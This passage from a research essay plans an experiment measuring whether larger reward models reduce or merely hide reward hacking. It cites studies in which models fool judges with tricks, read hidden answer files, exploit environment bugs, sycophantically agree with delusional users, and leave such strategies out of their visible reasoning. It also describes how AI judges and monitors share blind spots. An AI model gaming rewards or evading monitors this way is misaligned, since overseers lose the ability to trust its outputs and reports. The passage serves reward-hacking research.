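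Sorting exploits by type takes some judgment and covers only the types researchers recognize. Researchers can avoid both problems for a few exploits by planting them. Before collecting labels, they could train the starting policies to occasionally make two kinds of false quotation. One comes from a different story, with characters who don't appear in the passage, so most raters should notice it. The other is an invented sentence that fits the passage, which few raters would check in three minutes. A program can count both exactly by searching the passage and the other stories in the dataset.

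The two flaws must start out equally common. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, explain why. They taught a small policy 14 tricks that can fool a judge, such as answering with a single bracket, and varied how often it used each one. They then trained it against seven judges and used a hidden exact checker to see which trick took over first. Their prediction used a quantity they call exposure:

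exposure = outputs per training step × share that use the trick × share of those that the judge accepts

With 256 outputs per step, a trick that appears in 2% of them and works 60% of the time has an exposure of about 3. Exploitation took hold in 12 of the main runs, and in all 12 the trick with the highest exposure took over first. The trick with the highest acceptance rate from the judge took over first in only 6. No trick with an exposure below 1.92 took over within 300 steps.

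If the fitting quotations were more common at the start, the policy might exploit them first for that reason alone. With equal starting rates, any difference in exposure comes from how readily each reward model rewards the two flaws, which the experiment is meant to test.

Lyu and colleagues' results also help with setting up the experiment. Planting two tricks in 3 to 3.8% of the training examples was enough for exploitation to take hold in all six runs with this setup. Exploitation occurred only on hard questions, which the starting model had solved once or twice in eight attempts. In several runs, the model later switched from the first trick to one that the judge accepted more often, so researchers should count planted flaws throughout training.

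### What each outcome predicts

The table lists what should happen as the reward model grows while the policy and the KL divergence stay fixed.

| Measure | Even reduction | Uneven reduction | Displacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement between proxy and fresh raters | Rises | Rises | Rises |
| Accuracy of the answers | Rises | Rises | Could rise or fall |
| Exploit rate | Falls | Falls | Falls, unless new hidden exploits outnumber the obvious ones removed |
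| Exploits that hurried raters catch | Fall | Fall | Fall |
| Miss rate | About the same | Rises | Rises |
| Miss rate on matched questions | About the same | About the same | About the same or higher |
| Undetected exploits | Fall in line with the exploit rate | About the same | Rise |
| Undetected exploits with more time or help | Fall | About the same | Rise, unless time or help exposes the new ones |
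| Exploits that the panel misses | Fall | About the same | Rise, if the judges share the raters' blind spots |
| Planted flaw that raters notice | Rarer | Rarer | Rarer |
| Planted flaw that raters miss | Rarer | About as common | More common |

Many of these measures, including the ones developers can collect most easily, can't separate all three outcomes. The most useful are undetected exploits and the planted flaw that raters miss. Agreement between the proxy and the raters checks the experiment. If agreement doesn't rise with reward model size, the larger models are no better at predicting the raters, and the other rows don't apply.

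The researchers should decide in advance what "about the same" means, for example a change in undetected exploits of less than 2.5 percentage points. They should also expect the outcome to depend on the setting. The same reward model could produce an even reduction at 5 nats and displacement at 40 nats, or displacement only with the larger policy.

### How many judgments it takes

Suppose that raters miss 40% of the exploits with one reward model and 55% with another. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, the researchers need the following number of judgments for each reward model:

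n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.40 × 0.60 + 0.55 × 0.45) / 0.15² ≈ 170

This assumes that every judgment comes from a different person. In practice each rater judges several outputs, and some people are more trusting than others, so ten verdicts from one rater contain less information than ten from different raters. The formula that Hossain and colleagues apply to correlated AI judges works here too. If each rater judges *m* outputs and the verdicts have a correlation of ρ, the required number of judgments grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With ten outputs per rater and a correlation of 0.05, the factor is 1.45 and the total is about 250 judgments from 25 people.

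There are 24 combinations of reward model, policy and rating condition. With 250 exploits and 250 correct outputs for each combination, one level of optimization pressure requires 12,000 judgments. If half of these take three minutes each and the rest take twenty, the total is about 2,300 hours, plus another 1,000 for the original 20,000 comparisons. That is a lot of work but not absurd, since Jain and colleagues recruited for 800 hours in a single round.

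The rate of undetected exploits is harder to estimate precisely than the miss rate. With the rates from the earlier example, 170 independent judgments per reward model give estimates of 8.0% and 8.4%, with a margin of error of about 2.5 points on the difference. Most of the uncertainty comes from the small reward model, because any error in its miss rate is multiplied by an exploit rate of 40%, compared with 12% for the large one. About 1,800 independent judgments in total, with three quarters of them used for the small reward model's exploits, would reduce the margin to one point.

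Hiring more raters does not reduce the uncertainty caused by differences between training runs. If the true miss rate has a standard deviation of 5 points from run to run, then with five runs per setting, the margin of error on the difference between two settings' miss rates is at least 6 points, however many people judge the outputs. The analysis should therefore allow each run, question and rater its own baseline. Jain and colleagues used this kind of model for the individual items in their data.

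### Judges that make the same mistakes

Having the panel of AI judges do all this work would be much cheaper, but AI models tend to make the same mistakes, and two studies found that better models share more of them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Pairs of accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same trend, and also found that AI judges favor models whose mistakes resemble their own.

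Later work has not found an easy solution to this problem. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that the errors of two different kinds of judge were correlated, and stayed correlated when the researchers switched to each vendor's more advanced model. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, all nine judges agreed on about a third of the items in one dataset, and about 9% of those shared verdicts were wrong. Independent judges with the same accuracy would almost never all be wrong on the same item.

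The worst possibility for this experiment is that a larger reward model shares more mistakes with frontier judges than a small one does. Suppose that 10% of outputs are exploits with either reward model, but the panel misses 20% of them with the small one and 50% with the larger one. The measured exploit rate would fall from 8% to 5% even though the true rate had not changed. An experiment that used only AI judges could then show even reduction across all its measurements.

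Researchers can measure this bias by using the answer key to find what share of exploits the panel misses at each reward model size. They could then correct the panel's counts on similar tasks that have no answer key, although the correction might not carry over to very different tasks. Hossain and colleagues similarly recommend using a small set of trusted examples to estimate the judges' accuracy and shared mistakes before relying on their votes.

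### Two new instruments

Two methods from 2026 could help find exploits that nobody planted in the labels or thought to look for, but neither can replace human raters.

*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) puts loopholes into 21 text-based games by giving the player access to a simulated file system. The file system might contain the answer to a puzzle, for instance, or source code with a bug the player could exploit. Simple rules record every use of a loophole, so no judge has to interpret what happened.

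The experiment would need more than one kind of loophole, because a model can avoid one kind and still exploit another. GPT-5.4 never read a hidden answer file but exploited bugs in 28% of its trials. Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the file in 1.8% of its trials and exploited bugs in 36%. Models also cheated more as the games got harder, so a more capable policy could cheat less simply because it finds the games easier. Researchers would need to match difficulty as well.

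Roth and colleagues tested finished models, so their study does not cover training or compare reward models. To use the method here, researchers could add a file system to the programming task, with one loophole that a reviewer would notice in the record and one they would probably overlook. The rules might still misclassify some cases, since a policy can open a file out of something like curiosity or trigger a bug by accident. The method also requires an environment without other bugs, because the rules detect only planted loopholes.

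Counting known exploits can miss others. Gupta and Joshi report that tightening the environments in a related benchmark, *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), cut exploits from 6.5% to 0.8% with no loss of task success. But they describe the measured rates as lower bounds, since some exploits may go undetected, and add that better models may find subtler ones.

The second method searches for exploits that nobody planted. Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, kept the policy's weights fixed and had a frontier model rewrite the policy's instructions. The frontier model reads some of the policy's outputs and their rewards, then proposes new instructions. If these raise the reward, they join a pool of candidates for further rewriting. The result is about a page of plain-English instructions that a person can check for exploits.

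In one test, the reward favored agreeing with delusional ideas, but only when the user seemed to trust AI. The optimized instructions spelled out this strategy. Policies trained with reinforcement learning also adopted it, but rarely mentioned it in their written reasoning. In all three test environments, an AI monitor detected frequent exploitation more reliably from the optimized instructions than from the policies' reasoning.

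Researchers could run this search against every reward model in the experiment and get a readable list of exploits for each. They could then count how often those exploits appear in the policies from the main training runs. The search takes far fewer calls to the policy than reinforcement learning, which needed roughly 20 to 160 times as many.

However, a short list would be weak evidence that a larger reward model is safe. In two of the three environments, no set of instructions fully matched the reward from reinforcement learning, so the search can miss exploits that training finds. The frontier models also tended not to suggest exploits until Biddulph and Carroll explicitly asked for them. Exploits that the policy already uses without instructions may never appear on the list. The tests covered only one policy model and simple exploits, so the method might work less well on elaborate ones.

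The panel, the detection rules and the readable lists must stay out of training, because a policy rewarded for satisfying them will learn exploits that they miss. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses a detector in training to lower the reward for responses that look like exploits. This may be a good remedy: for one 8-billion-parameter model, sycophancy was 36.4% with the detector and 67.6% with ordinary PPO. But researchers would need a separate test to count the exploits that the detector misses.
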